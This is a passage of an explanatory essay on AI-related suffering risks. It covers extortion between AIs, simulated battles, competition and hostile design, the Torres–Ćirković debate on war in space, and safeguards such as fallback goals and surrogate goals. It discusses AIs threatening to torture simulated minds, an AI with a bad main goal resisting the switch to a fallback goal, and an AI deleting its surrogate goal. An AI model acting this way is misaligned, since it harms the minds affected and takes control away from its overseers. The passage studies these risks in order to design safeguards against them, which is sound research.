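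Sotala and Gloor list four ideas that raise the exchange rate: we should help the worst off first, making existing people happy matters more than creating new happy people, no amount of happiness can make up for torture, and happiness is only the absence of suffering. They chose not to survey opposing intuitions because they wanted only to show that many people have reason to care about s-risks. They concede, citing the philosopher Hilary Greaves, that it is very hard to build an acceptable theory on which creating people is neither good nor bad.

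The strictest views also have consequences that few people accept. A reader of Baumann's answers compared a world where seven billion people are tortured with one where an unimaginably large number of people live in bliss apart from one pinprick each. If only the total amount of suffering counts, the blissful world is worse. Someone can avoid this result by holding that no number of pinpricks adds up to torture, but then they can no longer simply add up suffering, as arguments about astronomical numbers often do.

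Some questions about what suffers are partly moral, though they sound factual. Tomasik gave himself about a 10 per cent chance of concluding, after enough reflection, that simple physical processes across much of the universe contain suffering. No experiment would settle that for him, because it depends on how broadly he decides to apply the word "suffering". Likewise, two people could agree on everything that happens inside a worker program and still disagree about whether it suffers.

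80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, states that nobody knows how likely s-risks are and that the answer depends largely on how the term is defined. It considers some future suffering very likely, potentially far more than there has been on Earth so far, especially if there are many more individuals. By the absolute definition, then, an s-risk may be quite likely for any civilisation that spreads widely, even a good one. The case that net suffering is likely is much weaker, and the case for pan-generational net suffering is weaker still, because suffering would have to exceed happiness over the whole of history.

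### How people received it

The 2017 texts quickly attracted readers. One reader called Daniel's talk the most important thing they had read on LessWrong in a long time and asked why everyone shouldn't work on s-risks. Others replied that LessWrong users had known about such dangers for years. Sotala disagreed, saying he remembered plenty of talk about AI killing everyone but no argument that worse outcomes deserved research of their own. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* presented his paper with Gloor to an audience interested in AI safety.

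Effective altruists have since come to take the idea seriously, but it has not become central to the movement. According to the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours rated s-risks a "potential highest priority area" in 2022, meaning that further study might place them among the world's most pressing problems. Baumann's introduction, which the Center for Reducing Suffering now publishes, calls their probability "not negligible", which is much more cautious than Daniel's comparison with extinction. A later LessWrong post, *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, asks why so few people in effective altruism and AI safety prioritize s-risks.

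Althaus and Gloor argue that people neglect s-risks because thinking about vast suffering is depressing, the victims may be strange or tiny minds that arouse little sympathy, and preventing extinction also appeals to people's wish to save themselves and their families. These reasons are plausible, but people who value future happiness highly, or who share Christiano's estimate of the odds, would also prioritize preventing extinction, so the neglect is poor evidence that people have misjudged the risk.

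## How could conflict between AI systems cause suffering on that scale?

An AI that doesn't care about suffering could cause a great deal of it even without rivals, but rivals give it more reasons to do so. Threatening torture can win concessions, and an AI that treats its workers kindly may fall behind one that doesn't.

Such conflicts require several powerful systems at once. Tomasik did not expect this in December 2013, when he wrote that whoever built the first AI could take over the world. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, he recalls that he had long leaned towards Yudkowsky's view that one system would rapidly become superintelligent on its own. In early 2014 a friend argued that limited computing power would slow AI down and that advances would spread through society. Tomasik also found it persuasive that an AI seeking world power alone would have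 to outpace an economy of 7 billion people, and would do better to specialise and sell its services. He soon came to think that many systems of similar ability might keep a balance of power, "at least for a while". The Center on Long-Term Risk dates the essay to 14 May 2014 and its last update to 3 January 2019. No earlier copy has turned up, so the 2014 wording is uncertain.

Two of Tomasik's colleagues, Baumann and Daniel, sorted s-risks by cause. According to DiGiovanni, Baumann distinguished three groups in 2018. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing some large goal, agential ones come from powerful beings who do harm intentionally, and natural ones arise without anyone's intervention. Daniel sorted them by whether the suffering is unintended, caused out of malice, or caused for strategic reasons. Baumann's agential group covers both malice and strategy. Daniel's scheme is more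 useful for conflicts because malicious agents, unlike strategic ones, keep causing suffering after it stops serving their other goals.

The table uses both schemes to classify four ways conflict could lead to suffering. The classification is an interpretation, since neither Baumann nor Daniel drew up this list.

| Mechanism | Where it appears | How fully it was worked out | Baumann's group | Daniel's intent |
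|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | Sotala and Gloor | A few sentences in several places, with no model | Agential | Strategic |
| Simulated battles | Tomasik | One paragraph | Incidental | None |
| Competition that erodes values | Sotala and Gloor | About a page, with examples | Incidental | None |
| Hostility that shapes an AI's goals | Tomasik's arms-race essay, Sotala and Gloor | Separate remarks | Either | Malice or none |

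### Threats against those who care

An extortionist can threaten a compassionate opponent by threatening to cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligent AI that comes into conflict with such an opponent and creates large numbers of suffering minds to force a concession, in a passage they reprint from Gloor's 2016 text. They also warn that an AI designed to reduce suffering could give other superintelligences a reason to create suffering. They don't explain why a rational AI would carry out a threat that had already failed, though they think research in economics, game theory and decision theory could be especially valuable here.

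An extortionist only loses by carrying out a threat after the target refuses, but an example with invented numbers shows how it can still happen. Suppose that if the target gives in, the extortionist gains 10 and the target loses 10. If the extortionist carries out the threat, it loses 5 and the target loses 100. Most targets give in, since losing 10 is better than losing 100, but 20 per cent never do, perhaps because they have bound themselves not to. The extortionist can't tell which targets these are.

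An extortionist who always carries out its threats has an expected gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, and the expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20. The policy benefits the extortionist on average, even though it loses whenever it carries out a threat. If a share *r* of targets never yields, the expected gain is 10 − 15*r* and the expected harm is 100*r*, as long as threats are still worth making.

| Share of targets that never yields | Extortionist's expected gain | Expected harm from carried-out threats |
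|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 7 | 20 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 50 |
| 65% | 0.25 | 65 |
| 70% | −0.5, so it makes no threats | 0 |

Refusing to give in protects everyone only if enough targets do it. When fewer than two thirds of targets refuse, each additional refuser increases the expected harm. Above two thirds, the threats stop. If the extortionist could recognise the refusers, it would leave them alone and never have to carry out a threat. Hidden resolve, which is one of Fearon's explanations of war, therefore causes harm here too.

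The example assumes that the extortionist keeps its word, which it might do to protect its reputation. Suppose there is a chance *p* of another target after each one, and nobody will believe the extortionist again if it backs down once. Its reputation is then worth 7*p*/(1 − *p*) on average. When *p* is above 5/12, or about 42 per cent, that is more than the 5 it loses by carrying out the threat. An AI might also commit itself in advance, by changing its own goals or handing the threat over to a program it can't recall. Humans find this hard, and nobody knows how easily an AI could do it or prove to a rival that it had.

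The amount of suffering depends on what is at stake. To make a rival give up a galaxy, an AI has to threaten something the rival considers worse than losing it. A rival who gives suffering enormous weight will yield to a smaller threat, so people with the institute's values would be the easiest to extort. An AI could also threaten the same amount of suffering with fewer resources by creating minds optimised for suffering.

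Nuclear deterrence is the closest real example. Governments have spent decades threatening to kill millions of people, so capable and fairly rational actors do make such threats, though no government has carried one out since 1945. But nuclear deterrence mostly protects what a state already has, and a threat that demands something new is harder to make credible. Nuclear powers can also destroy each other, whereas an AI that doesn't care about suffering can't be deterred by the threat of suffering in return. It would still care about its resources, so a compassionate rival could threaten those instead.

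### Simulated battles

Tomasik thought that AIs might cause suffering just by planning for war. Some game programs choose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game and concentrates on the moves that have done best so far. He mentioned the strategy game *Total War: Rome II*, whose simulated actions are too primitive to matter much morally. Superintelligent rivals might plan real wars in a similar way, and he argued that accurate results would require detailed simulations of the battles. The simulated fighters might then be able to suffer. He expected a better method to replace Monte Carlo tree search, but doubted that planners would ever stop needing some sort of simulation.

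If an AI compared 1,000 strategies by simulating each one 1,000 times, with 100,000 soldiers in each battle, it would create 10¹¹ simulated soldiers, roughly the number of people who have ever lived, to make a single decision. The soldiers might exist only for the length of a battle, but the AI might make such decisions constantly.

The argument's weak point is its claim about detail. A planner wants to predict who will win, so a soldier's terror is relevant only if it affects the result. A formula for how quickly frightened units break might predict that as well as simulating a hundred thousand frightened minds, with a tiny fraction of the computation. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google's AI company DeepMind that played the board game Go, no longer played games out to the end during its search. It used a trained neural network to estimate who was winning. The planner might need more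 detail about the enemy's commanders, whose choices are harder to reduce to a formula, but there are far fewer commanders than soldiers.

Tomasik did not estimate how likely any of this was. The passage is hard to date. The essay goes back to 2011, but the game came out in September 2013, and no version of the passage from before 2019 has turned up. Sotala and Gloor discuss several reasons why an AI might simulate minds, but they do not mention battles.

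This could happen without an actual war. Two AIs that never fought could keep simulating battles for as long as each feared the other, and they would have the most reason to do so when they were evenly matched and the outcome was hardest to predict.

### Values given up to keep pace

Competition can also lead to suffering without any threats or battles. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) warned about beings who care only about competing. Sotala and Gloor built on this warning and on *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), in which the blogger Scott Alexander describes situations where people must either sacrifice something they value or lose to others who do. His examples include arms races and overused common land. He also notes that nearly everyone would be better off if each country halved its armed forces and spent the savings on infrastructure, but nobody has an incentive to make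 this happen. Sotala and Gloor concluded that the world might reach an outcome full of suffering even if everybody wanted to prevent it.

A slightly slower growth rate can reduce a faction's share to almost nothing if competition lasts long enough. Suppose two equally large factions of digital minds compete for the same resources. One spends part of its income keeping its workers content and grows by 9 per cent a year, while the other spends nothing on this and grows by 10 per cent. After 250 years the kinder faction makes up about 9 per cent of the total, and after 500 years about 1 per cent. It could avoid this by treating its workers as badly as its rival does. The example assumes that keeping workers content slows growth. If it instead speeds growth by making them more productive, the kinder faction would gain the larger share.

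It is harder to argue that competition would cause suffering than that it would destroy what we value. Bostrom feared "the gradual elimination of all forms of being worth caring about", and a galaxy of efficient machines that feel nothing would fit that description. Someone who values happiness would consider it a catastrophe, but on the strictest suffering-focused views it would be about as good as a future can get, because it contains no suffering. Competition leads to an s-risk only if the most competitive minds are sentient and their experiences are mostly bad.

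Sotala and Gloor filled this gap with a general argument that competition pushes civilisation in directions that are effectively random with respect to human values, that random changes are usually for the worse, and that the effects of bad events last longer than those of good ones. They claimed only that this "suggests (though does not guarantee)" massive suffering, which is about as much as the evidence supports. A random change is likely to destroy something people value, but it may do so by removing feeling altogether, in which case there would be no suffering. They quote Bostrom's picture of the bad case, a worker on a steep treadmill whose next break is 49 years away and will also be his death. Bostrom offered this as a possibility that nobody can rule out.

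A single world order would stop competition on Earth, but an AI that controlled Earth might still fear competition from aliens, a suggestion Tomasik credits to Oesterheld. The AI might then rush to build more powerful successors without being able to check that they shared all its goals, and its values could drift with each generation. This extends Bostrom's argument to a single world order, which he had treated as the solution. The scenario depends on the AI expecting to meet aliens, and such an AI would also have a strong reason to be careful, since a successor with different goals could be as dangerous to it as the aliens.

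### AI built by enemies

Hostility between people could shape an AI's goals. In his arms-race essay, Tomasik argued that threatened governments would treat AI as a weapon and might refuse to let it take their enemies' wishes into account. In his later essay on AI, he added that AI might turn out like nuclear weapons, which everyone fears but countries can't stop building because of an arms race. He thought challenging "us-vs.-them prejudices" could therefore be valuable.

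Some motives common in wartime could lead an AI to be cruel to half of humanity rather than just ignore it. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Joshua Greene's view that morality evolved to help people cooperate within a group and fight those outside it, which leaves them poorly prepared for problems that require agreement between groups. They also note that many people want criminals to suffer severely, and that advanced technology could be used to keep "criminals and other undesirables" alive and torture them forever. Victors often regard the defeated side as criminals. An AI that faithfully carried out the wishes of people who had just won a terrible war might therefore do more harm than one whose goals had nothing to do with humans.

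Hostility could also make design errors worse. Sotala and Gloor warned that a small change to a recipe for utopia could lead to much more suffering than a completely different goal would. An AI built for deterrence would need a good model of what its enemies dread, and it would already have that model if it malfunctioned. A system built to run factories would have less use for one.

This is the least developed of the four mechanisms, because the parts of the argument come from texts on other subjects and nobody at the institute estimated how often wartime hatred would outlast the war. Victorious armies have committed terrible reprisals, but the United States helped rebuild West Germany and Japan within a few years of the Second World War. A government that hands power to an AI during a war may never reach that kind of reconciliation, unless the AI can revise its goals when its makers revise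 theirs.

### Torres and Ćirković on war in space

In 2018 the philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued in the journal *Futures* that colonising space would create conditions for catastrophic war, so humanity should delay it for as long as possible. Torres did not belong to the institute but used its idea of suffering risks. The philosopher John Danaher laid out the argument in a 2018 blog post, *Thomas Hobbes in Space*.

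The argument begins with the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes's view that people without a government fight over scarce goods, out of fear, and to win a reputation that will deter others. He thought only a powerful state, which he called Leviathan, could stop the fighting. Torres argued that nobody could create a Leviathan for space. Colonists would develop into different species with different emotions, and the distances would make common institutions almost impossible. Long-range weapons would make deterrence unreliable. Democracy and trade may help keep states on Earth at peace, but colonies might have neither.

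Torres directed this against Bostrom's maxipok rule, which is to maximise the chance of an outcome without an existential catastrophe. Torres preferred maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the least bad worst case. Bostrom had dismissed maximin because, if extinction is the worst case whatever we do, following the rule would mean enjoying ourselves as if extinction were imminent. Sotala and Gloor had already replied in 2017 that this objection fails if some outcomes are worse than extinction. They thought the two rules might not differ much in practice, whereas Torres used maximin to reject colonisation.

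The Serbian astrophysicist Milan Ćirković agreed in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018) that any strategy for humanity's future in space should consider s-risks, but he found the picture of endless war unconvincing. He argued mainly from logistics. Attackers would have to send forces across interstellar distances, while defenders would have far better information and could destroy whatever the attackers had come to steal. Billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources without a fight. He also calculated what it would take to destroy the Milky Way, one of the feats Torres had imagined. Pulling its stars apart would require about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns, and would take tens or hundreds of millions of years.

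These points largely rule out plunder as a motive and weapons that destroy galaxies. They don't fully answer the argument from fear, because a colony may attack a neighbour to remove a possible danger. Danaher thought isolation would reduce fear too. He asked why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing, and thought a crowded Earth might be more dangerous. His answer is reasonable as long as those neighbours can't reach us.

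Ćirković also complained that Torres treated all distances alike. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system, and years or decades between neighbouring stars, which he compared to delays in ancient empires. They take thousands or millions of years only across a galaxy or beyond. This weakens Torres's argument considerably, because colonies close enough to fight easily may also be close enough to share a government, and distances too great for a shared government also make fighting hard. Intermediate distances remain a problem, since ancient empires had both long delays and many wars.

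Ćirković was less convincing about motives. He argued that aggression comes from natural selection, and that digital minds that can easily copy themselves will lose it. Yet later in the same paper he argued that an AI with the goal of building spaceships would quickly defeat one with the goal of making paperclips, and would spread its values through the universe. This would also be a form of selection, and it would favour expansion. Digital minds might lose the anger and tribal loyalty of their biological ancestors and still fight over resources for practical reasons.

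He also objected on political grounds. If diversity leads to war, he wrote, the same reasoning would justify suppressing diversity on Earth. He added that the worst atrocities in history came from attempts to impose uniformity. In a footnote he acknowledged that much of this could apply to Bostrom's singleton. It therefore also applies to the world government that Tomasik hoped for, at least if that government could keep the peace only by controlling how people and their descendants change.

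Much of the exchange is about war rather than suffering, and a weapon that destroys a planet may kill everyone on it quickly. In Torres's account, the suffering comes partly from civilisations that "wallow in perpetual anxiety" between wars, and partly from huge simulations full of agony, which Torres thought somebody somewhere would run. Ćirković replied that Torres ignored the benefits of simulations, which would make up for the harm "even on the most suffering-averse moral theories". This is false of the strictest suffering-focused views, which hold that no benefit can make up for such harm. He added that wild animals would go on suffering if humanity stayed on Earth and died out. Later in his paper, he argued more convincingly that most of the dangers Torres described, such as the emergence of very different kinds of mind, are likely to arise even if nobody colonises space.

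### Would the fighting end, or never start?

Wars on Earth end, and Tomasik expected conflicts between AIs to end too. He argued that competition is not a stable state, so eventually one faction will win or the factions will agree to cooperate. A single world order, or "singleton", could then last because computers, unlike human kings, can reprogram their servants to want to obey. He acknowledged that an agreement might break down if the factions still disagreed. He also thought a singleton would consider the consequences of its actions much more carefully than humanity does, although competing AIs might begin engineering on the scale of the solar system before a singleton had fully formed.

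A short conflict could still cause suffering on that scale. If an AI tortured one in a billion of the 10²⁵ minds that a star might support for one day, its victims would endure 10¹⁶ days of torture, or about 27 trillion years. All human lives so far add up to about 4 trillion years, assuming 100 billion people who lived 40 years each. A war that ended within a week could therefore be an s-risk by the absolute definition, though counting animal suffering would raise the threshold. The objection is stronger against the relative definition, since one day of suffering matters little in a future of billions of years unless the war also decides who rules afterwards.

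If a cruel or indifferent side wins a war between AI systems, its values may well become permanent, and the suffering can continue in peacetime. The end of competition is good only if the survivors care about suffering or have agreed to respect those who do.

The second objection is that superintelligent agents would bargain rather than fight, because fighting wastes resources. Tomasik's 2013 argument that rivals could nearly always gain from compromise supports this objection. But extortion is itself a form of bargaining. In the example with the 20 per cent who refuse, every other target reaches a deal with the extortionist, and the harm occurs because the extortionist has committed to punishing refusal and some targets have committed to not yielding. More intelligence would help both sides foresee this, but it might also encourage each to commit first so that the other has to adapt, and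 if both make such commitments, neither can back down.

Bargaining could even increase the demand for simulated battles. Two rivals need some idea of who would win before they can agree on a fair division, and a detailed simulation would be one way to find out. The objection is strongest when applied to open war. Bargaining does little to prevent threats, and even less to prevent the erosion of values, which can happen without any fighting.

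### Would an alien mind bother?

A third objection is that an AI with values unlike ours would have no interest in making us suffer. A paperclip maximiser, for example, might create suffering workers if they were useful, but unlike a sadist, it would have no reason to produce the worst possible experiences.

The objection is a good one against malice, but an extortionist can make a strategic threat without caring about suffering, as long as it knows that someone else does. A paperclip maximiser could torture simulated people to make a compassionate rival hand over iron, and its indifference to their suffering would make the threat more believable.

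The same reasoning limits the danger. If every powerful AI had alien values, none could put pressure on the others by threatening to cause suffering. The paperclip maximiser and the staple maximiser would threaten to destroy each other's paperclips and staples. Extortion through suffering therefore requires at least one party that cares about suffering and has something to give, and at least one other that is ruthless enough to exploit that. This could happen if some developers succeed in giving their AI humane values and others fail. Partial success could in this respect be worse than complete failure, although a humane AI would also be the only party trying to relieve suffering from other causes.

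Tomasik considered the same question for a single AI. He thought paperclip maximisers would probably be less humane than an AI with human values, and that some would cause much more suffering and others less. Magnus Vinding, who also writes about reducing suffering, reports in *Thoughts on AI pause* that Tomasik sees a 52 per cent chance that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. Vinding finds no clear consensus on the matter.

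## What safeguards did it propose, and what became of them?

Tomasik's remedies for arms races were mostly political. From 2016 the institute also looked for safeguards that engineers could build into an AI to reduce the suffering an accident or conflict would cause. Most of these ideas never developed beyond a page or two. One of them, the surrogate goal, grew into a branch of game theory, and researchers have since tried it on language models.

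### Avoiding the worst instead of reaching the best

In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) proposed that some researchers work on what happens if the attempt to bring about a utopia with AI fails. For that attempt to succeed, four things all have to go right. The right people have to build the first superintelligent system, and they need a good description of the values it should have, a way to put those values into a machine, and protection against failures that are hard to foresee. Gloor thought it was easier to avoid a limited set of terrible outcomes than to achieve one very specific good one.

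He called a measure "fail-safe" if it would reduce the suffering caused by an AI that had escaped control. Few people had worked on such measures, and he expected almost no one, whatever their values, to object to them. He credited Tomasik with the central idea.

A surviving copy of Gloor's paper from the institute's old website is dated June 2016 but links to a blog post of 8 July 2016, so someone edited it after the cover date. In that copy's subtitle, Gloor wrote that fail-safe measures "might be our top intervention". The subtitle on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site is just "In favor of 'fail-safe' measures".

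The claim that the worst outcomes are easier to avoid is hard to reconcile with the argument Gloor made with Althaus a few months later, that many different events could lead to vast suffering. If that argument is right, a safeguard against one of those events would not prevent the others. Fail-safe measures look more promising against outcomes that require a rare and specific mistake than against an indifferent AI that builds suffering workers because they are useful.

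Gloor was especially worried about "near misses", in which careful people almost succeed in giving an AI good values. For example, an AI might try to fill the universe with happy creatures but get the conditions for their happiness wrong and make them miserable. He thought a near miss could cause more suffering than an AI with goals unrelated to people. If so, ordinary safety research could make things worse for a time by turning complete failures into near misses. He therefore wanted researchers to solve the problems behind the worst near misses first.

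He also argued that some uncontrolled AIs would be worse than others. Matter that a paperclip maximiser uses for anything else can't become paperclips, so it has a reason to keep its research and simulations small. An AI that wants only to protect a single paperclip could use whole galaxies to guard it, and its simulations might contain suffering minds. Gloor credited this idea to Shulman. He also noted that a paperclip protector might be easier to bargain with. He feared that systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, would be like the protector if they seized control of their own reward signal, so he considered safety work on reinforcement learning particularly promising. Companies now use this method to train their leading models, so the area he chose is relevant, though his reasoning about spare galaxies remains speculative.

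### Fallback goals and how a rival could exploit them

Gloor's most concrete proposal was a backup goal. Designers would give an AI a main goal and a set of safety tests. If the AI failed the tests, it would switch to a simpler, less ambitious goal that was less likely to cause disaster. For early experiments, he suggested "dummy goals", which would be easy to program and interesting enough to measure progress, and would do little harm if the system unexpectedly became superintelligent.

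Sotala and Gloor repeated the proposal in 2017 under the name "fallback goal". They suggested that an AI could also have the task of giving people more time to solve alignment properly. They admitted that people with different values might not agree on the safety tests, and that the switch might happen at the wrong moment or not at all. A harder problem is that an AI with a bad main goal has a reason to prevent the switch, because it will achieve less of that goal afterwards. Designers would need to keep control of the switch after losing control of everything else. Gloor had pointed to existing research on AI systems that accept correction or interruption, but nobody had solved the problem.

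A fallback goal of reducing suffering, which might seem the obvious choice for a group like the institute, would invite the extortion that Sotala and Gloor feared if several AIs held power. If an AI controlled ten star systems and fell back to caring only about suffering, a paperclip maximiser could start creating suffering minds and offer to stop in return for nine of the systems. The first AI would accept if it believed the threat, since it wanted the systems only as a means of reducing suffering. Gloor's 2016 text had mentioned war between AIs but not this danger.

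Little seems to have come of fallback goals. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, published on Baumann's website, took up Gloor's proposal and described the research so far as mostly theoretical. The Center on Long-Term Risk's review of its work in 2025 mentions neither backup goals nor dummy goals.

### Keeping designs far from disaster

Yudkowsky, who did not work for the institute, proposed a safeguard in the design of the AI itself, which Sotala and Gloor also recommended. His page *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which he last edited on 5 December 2017, defines a "hyperexistential" risk as the risk of an AI doing something worse than killing everyone quickly. He wanted designs that no simple error could turn into such an AI.

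Suppose an AI contains an exact description of human values, *V*, and tries to maximize *V*. If an error reverses the sign, the AI will try to minimize *V* and create the world people would hate most. An extortionist could also use *V* to find the most effective threat. An AI built to maximize paperclips contains no such description, so reversing its goal only makes it avoid paperclips.

Yudkowsky proposed leaving a complete description of human values out of early systems. These systems would carry out limited tasks and avoid any large effects that their operators had not approved. Their trainers could give the same "bad" label to death and to everything worse than death, so that the AI would never learn which outcomes people fear most. He thought this precaution was practical because an AI would have to go wrong in a very specific way to cause a catastrophe worse than extinction. He did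 not think extinction could be avoided as easily, since any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it.

One drawback of the proposal is that it rules out teaching an early AI everything that people value, which much alignment research aims to do. It also fits today's language models poorly, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including detailed accounts of what people dread.

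### How a surrogate goal works

Yudkowsky also considered giving an AI a decoy, a harmless event that it would regard as the worst possible outcome. He rejected the idea, but the institute's researchers had come up with it independently and thought it could work. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann published it and coined the name "surrogate goals" in 2017. His post appeared on the institute's site in February 2018. No copy from before 2019 has turned up, so the details below come from the current version.

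Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who likes money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. To guard against this, Alice changes her goals from *U* to *U* + *V*, where *V* is an intense desire to prevent the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres wide. Bob can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

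The example of extortion from the previous section shows the effect in numbers.

| What happens | Threatener | Target, by its original goals | Target, with the surrogate goal added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives in | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| The target refuses, and the threatener kills | −5 | −100 | −100 |
| The target refuses, and the threatener makes the sphere | −5 | 0 | −100 |

If the target refuses 20 per cent of the time, the threatener expects to gain 7 with either threat, so it loses nothing by switching to the sphere. The switch reduces the target's expected loss, measured by its original goals, from 28 to 8. The remaining 8 is the expected loss from giving in, which a surrogate goal does not prevent.

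Baumann thought the method suited AI systems better than people, who can't easily choose what to care about. The method deals only with threats, so it would do nothing about simulated battles or competition that rewards neglecting workers.

### When a surrogate goal fails

The threatener has to believe the surrogate goal is real. If Bob thinks the sphere is a trick, he will go on threatening Alice's life. Baumann argued that this leaves her no worse off, since she still cares about her life and responds as she always did. But once she has changed her goals, she has a reason to keep quiet about the sphere, because people who know about it can use it to threaten her. Announcing the change beforehand is easier. AI systems might one day prove their goals by letting others run a faithful simulation of them, and their makers could include a surrogate goal from the start.

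The new threat also has to be about as attractive to the threatener as the old one. If making the sphere cost Bob only 1 instead of 5, his expected gain would rise from 7 to 7.8, and threats would stay profitable until 91 per cent of targets refused, up from 67 per cent. If it cost him 8, the gain would be only 6.4 and he would go back to threatening murder. A change that makes extortion less profitable could also provoke threateners to punish anyone who adopts it, by attacking what the target originally cared about.

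This balance is difficult to strike because threateners know their own costs better than their targets do. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem. Suppose a murder threat costs half of all threateners 4 and a sphere threat costs them 6, and the reverse is true for the rest. The two threats are equally costly on average, but each threatener picks the one that is less costly for them, so half still threaten murder. The target could respond by giving in to murder threats slightly less often. That would push threateners towards the sphere, but it would be dangerous with a threatener who did not understand the scheme.

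Yudkowsky objected that the AI would not keep the goal. Once people start threatening it with spheres, the AI can see that it would be safer if it stopped caring about spheres. It might delete the goal or protect the first decoy with a second one. Baumann replied that designers could make the AI care about keeping its goals, though he admitted that nobody knew quite how to do this. An AI could also choose a policy in advance and stick to it. If taking sphere threats seriously is the policy that best protects its original goals, it doesn't need to change what it cares about.

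Other conditions are also hard to meet. The goal must come up rarely enough not to distract the AI from its work, and it must not overlap with what the AI already values. "Prevent murder" would be a poor choice for Alice, because Bob could attack both goals at once by killing her. The AI could avoid distraction by caring about the sphere only when someone makes it as a threat, but it would then have to tell threats from ordinary offers to trade. A decoy may also fail to protect someone in a group. If Alice's relatives each choose a different decoy, a threat to murder her still frightens the whole family, while a threat to make a sphere frightens only her, so Bob may prefer to threaten murder.

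### An experiment in making learners cooperate

Baumann also worked on cooperation at University College London. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) tested whether an outside program could teach selfish learners to cooperate. In the experiments, two learners played a simple game 4,000 times. Each learner had one number that set its chance of cooperating, and adjusted it in whatever direction raised its own reward. Both began with a 25 per cent chance of cooperating.

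A third program, the planner, could add or subtract up to 3 points from each player's reward after seeing what both had done. It tried to maximise the players' total reward from the original game, minus a small penalty for intervening. Its adjustments didn't count towards that total, so they could help only by changing what the players learned. The planner calculated how each adjustment would alter the players' next learning step and chose adjustments that would lead to better play.

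The researchers used three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, players are tempted to exploit a cooperating partner and fear being exploited. In Chicken they have only the temptation, and in Stag Hunt only the fear. The table gives the chance that both players cooperated at the end, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | No planner | With planner | 4,000 games after the planner stopped | Planner could only move points between players |
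|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% | 91.4% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 98.9% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 69.2% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation. Once defection was rare, it switched to punishing defection, which by then required few punishments, but cooperation collapsed after the planner stopped. In Stag Hunt, cooperation lasted because neither player could gain by defecting alone. The 69.2 per cent is an average of very uneven results, with the spread one would expect if seven runs succeeded and three failed. The planner also raised the average chance of cooperation to a high level in a ten-player prisoner's dilemma.

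These results are relevant to the dispute over what kind of game an AI race is. Temporary enforcement might be enough if the race is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, which resembles Stag Hunt, but enforcement must be permanent if the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

However, the learners were far simpler than states or companies. They had no memory, so they couldn't retaliate, and the planner could see how they learned. When the planner had to estimate the effects of its payments from the learners' behaviour, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3 per cent, and the planner paid out about four times as much per game. The experiment also assumed a powerful, benevolent planner, a role Tomasik hoped a world government would play.

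Baumann is the only documented link between this experiment and the institute. The paper lists no affiliation with the institute and cites none of its texts, although it addresses the institute's concern about conflicts between artificial agents. The experiment later became a chapter of *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer developed surrogate goals into a more general theory of safe Pareto improvements, which they published in a journal on autonomous agents in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if the parties can rely on it without knowing how their conflict would otherwise have ended.

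*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve, and both do badly if both dare. If each expects the other to swerve, no fixed compromise will satisfy them, because each thinks it would do better without one. Instead, they agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and that both will act on the two papers according to fixed rules. The first number in each pair is player 1's payoff.

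| Choices | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| 1 dares, 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| 1 swerves, 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The rules move every payoff halfway towards 5, which is possible because player 2 has a third option, conceding, that gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never normally choose it, but it produces the largest combined payoff. If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 gives 3 of that 8 to player 2, leaving player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real clash, and otherwise both swerve.

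Since the rules shrink and shift all the payoffs in the same way, each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If both write down what they would have done anyway, neither can end up worse off. They also don't have to agree on how likely each is to win, as the factions in Tomasik's account of compromise did in order to settle on a division. The rules could help even Fearon's two overconfident states, since each would expect to win the new game too. But the players must be able to bind themselves to the rules, so the commitment problem remains. The argument also depends on the players treating both games alike, and someone who would never risk −9 might be less careful about −2.

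A surrogate goal is a special case in which only one side has to change anything. The threatener and the AI face the same choices as before, but carrying out the threat no longer harms the AI's owner.

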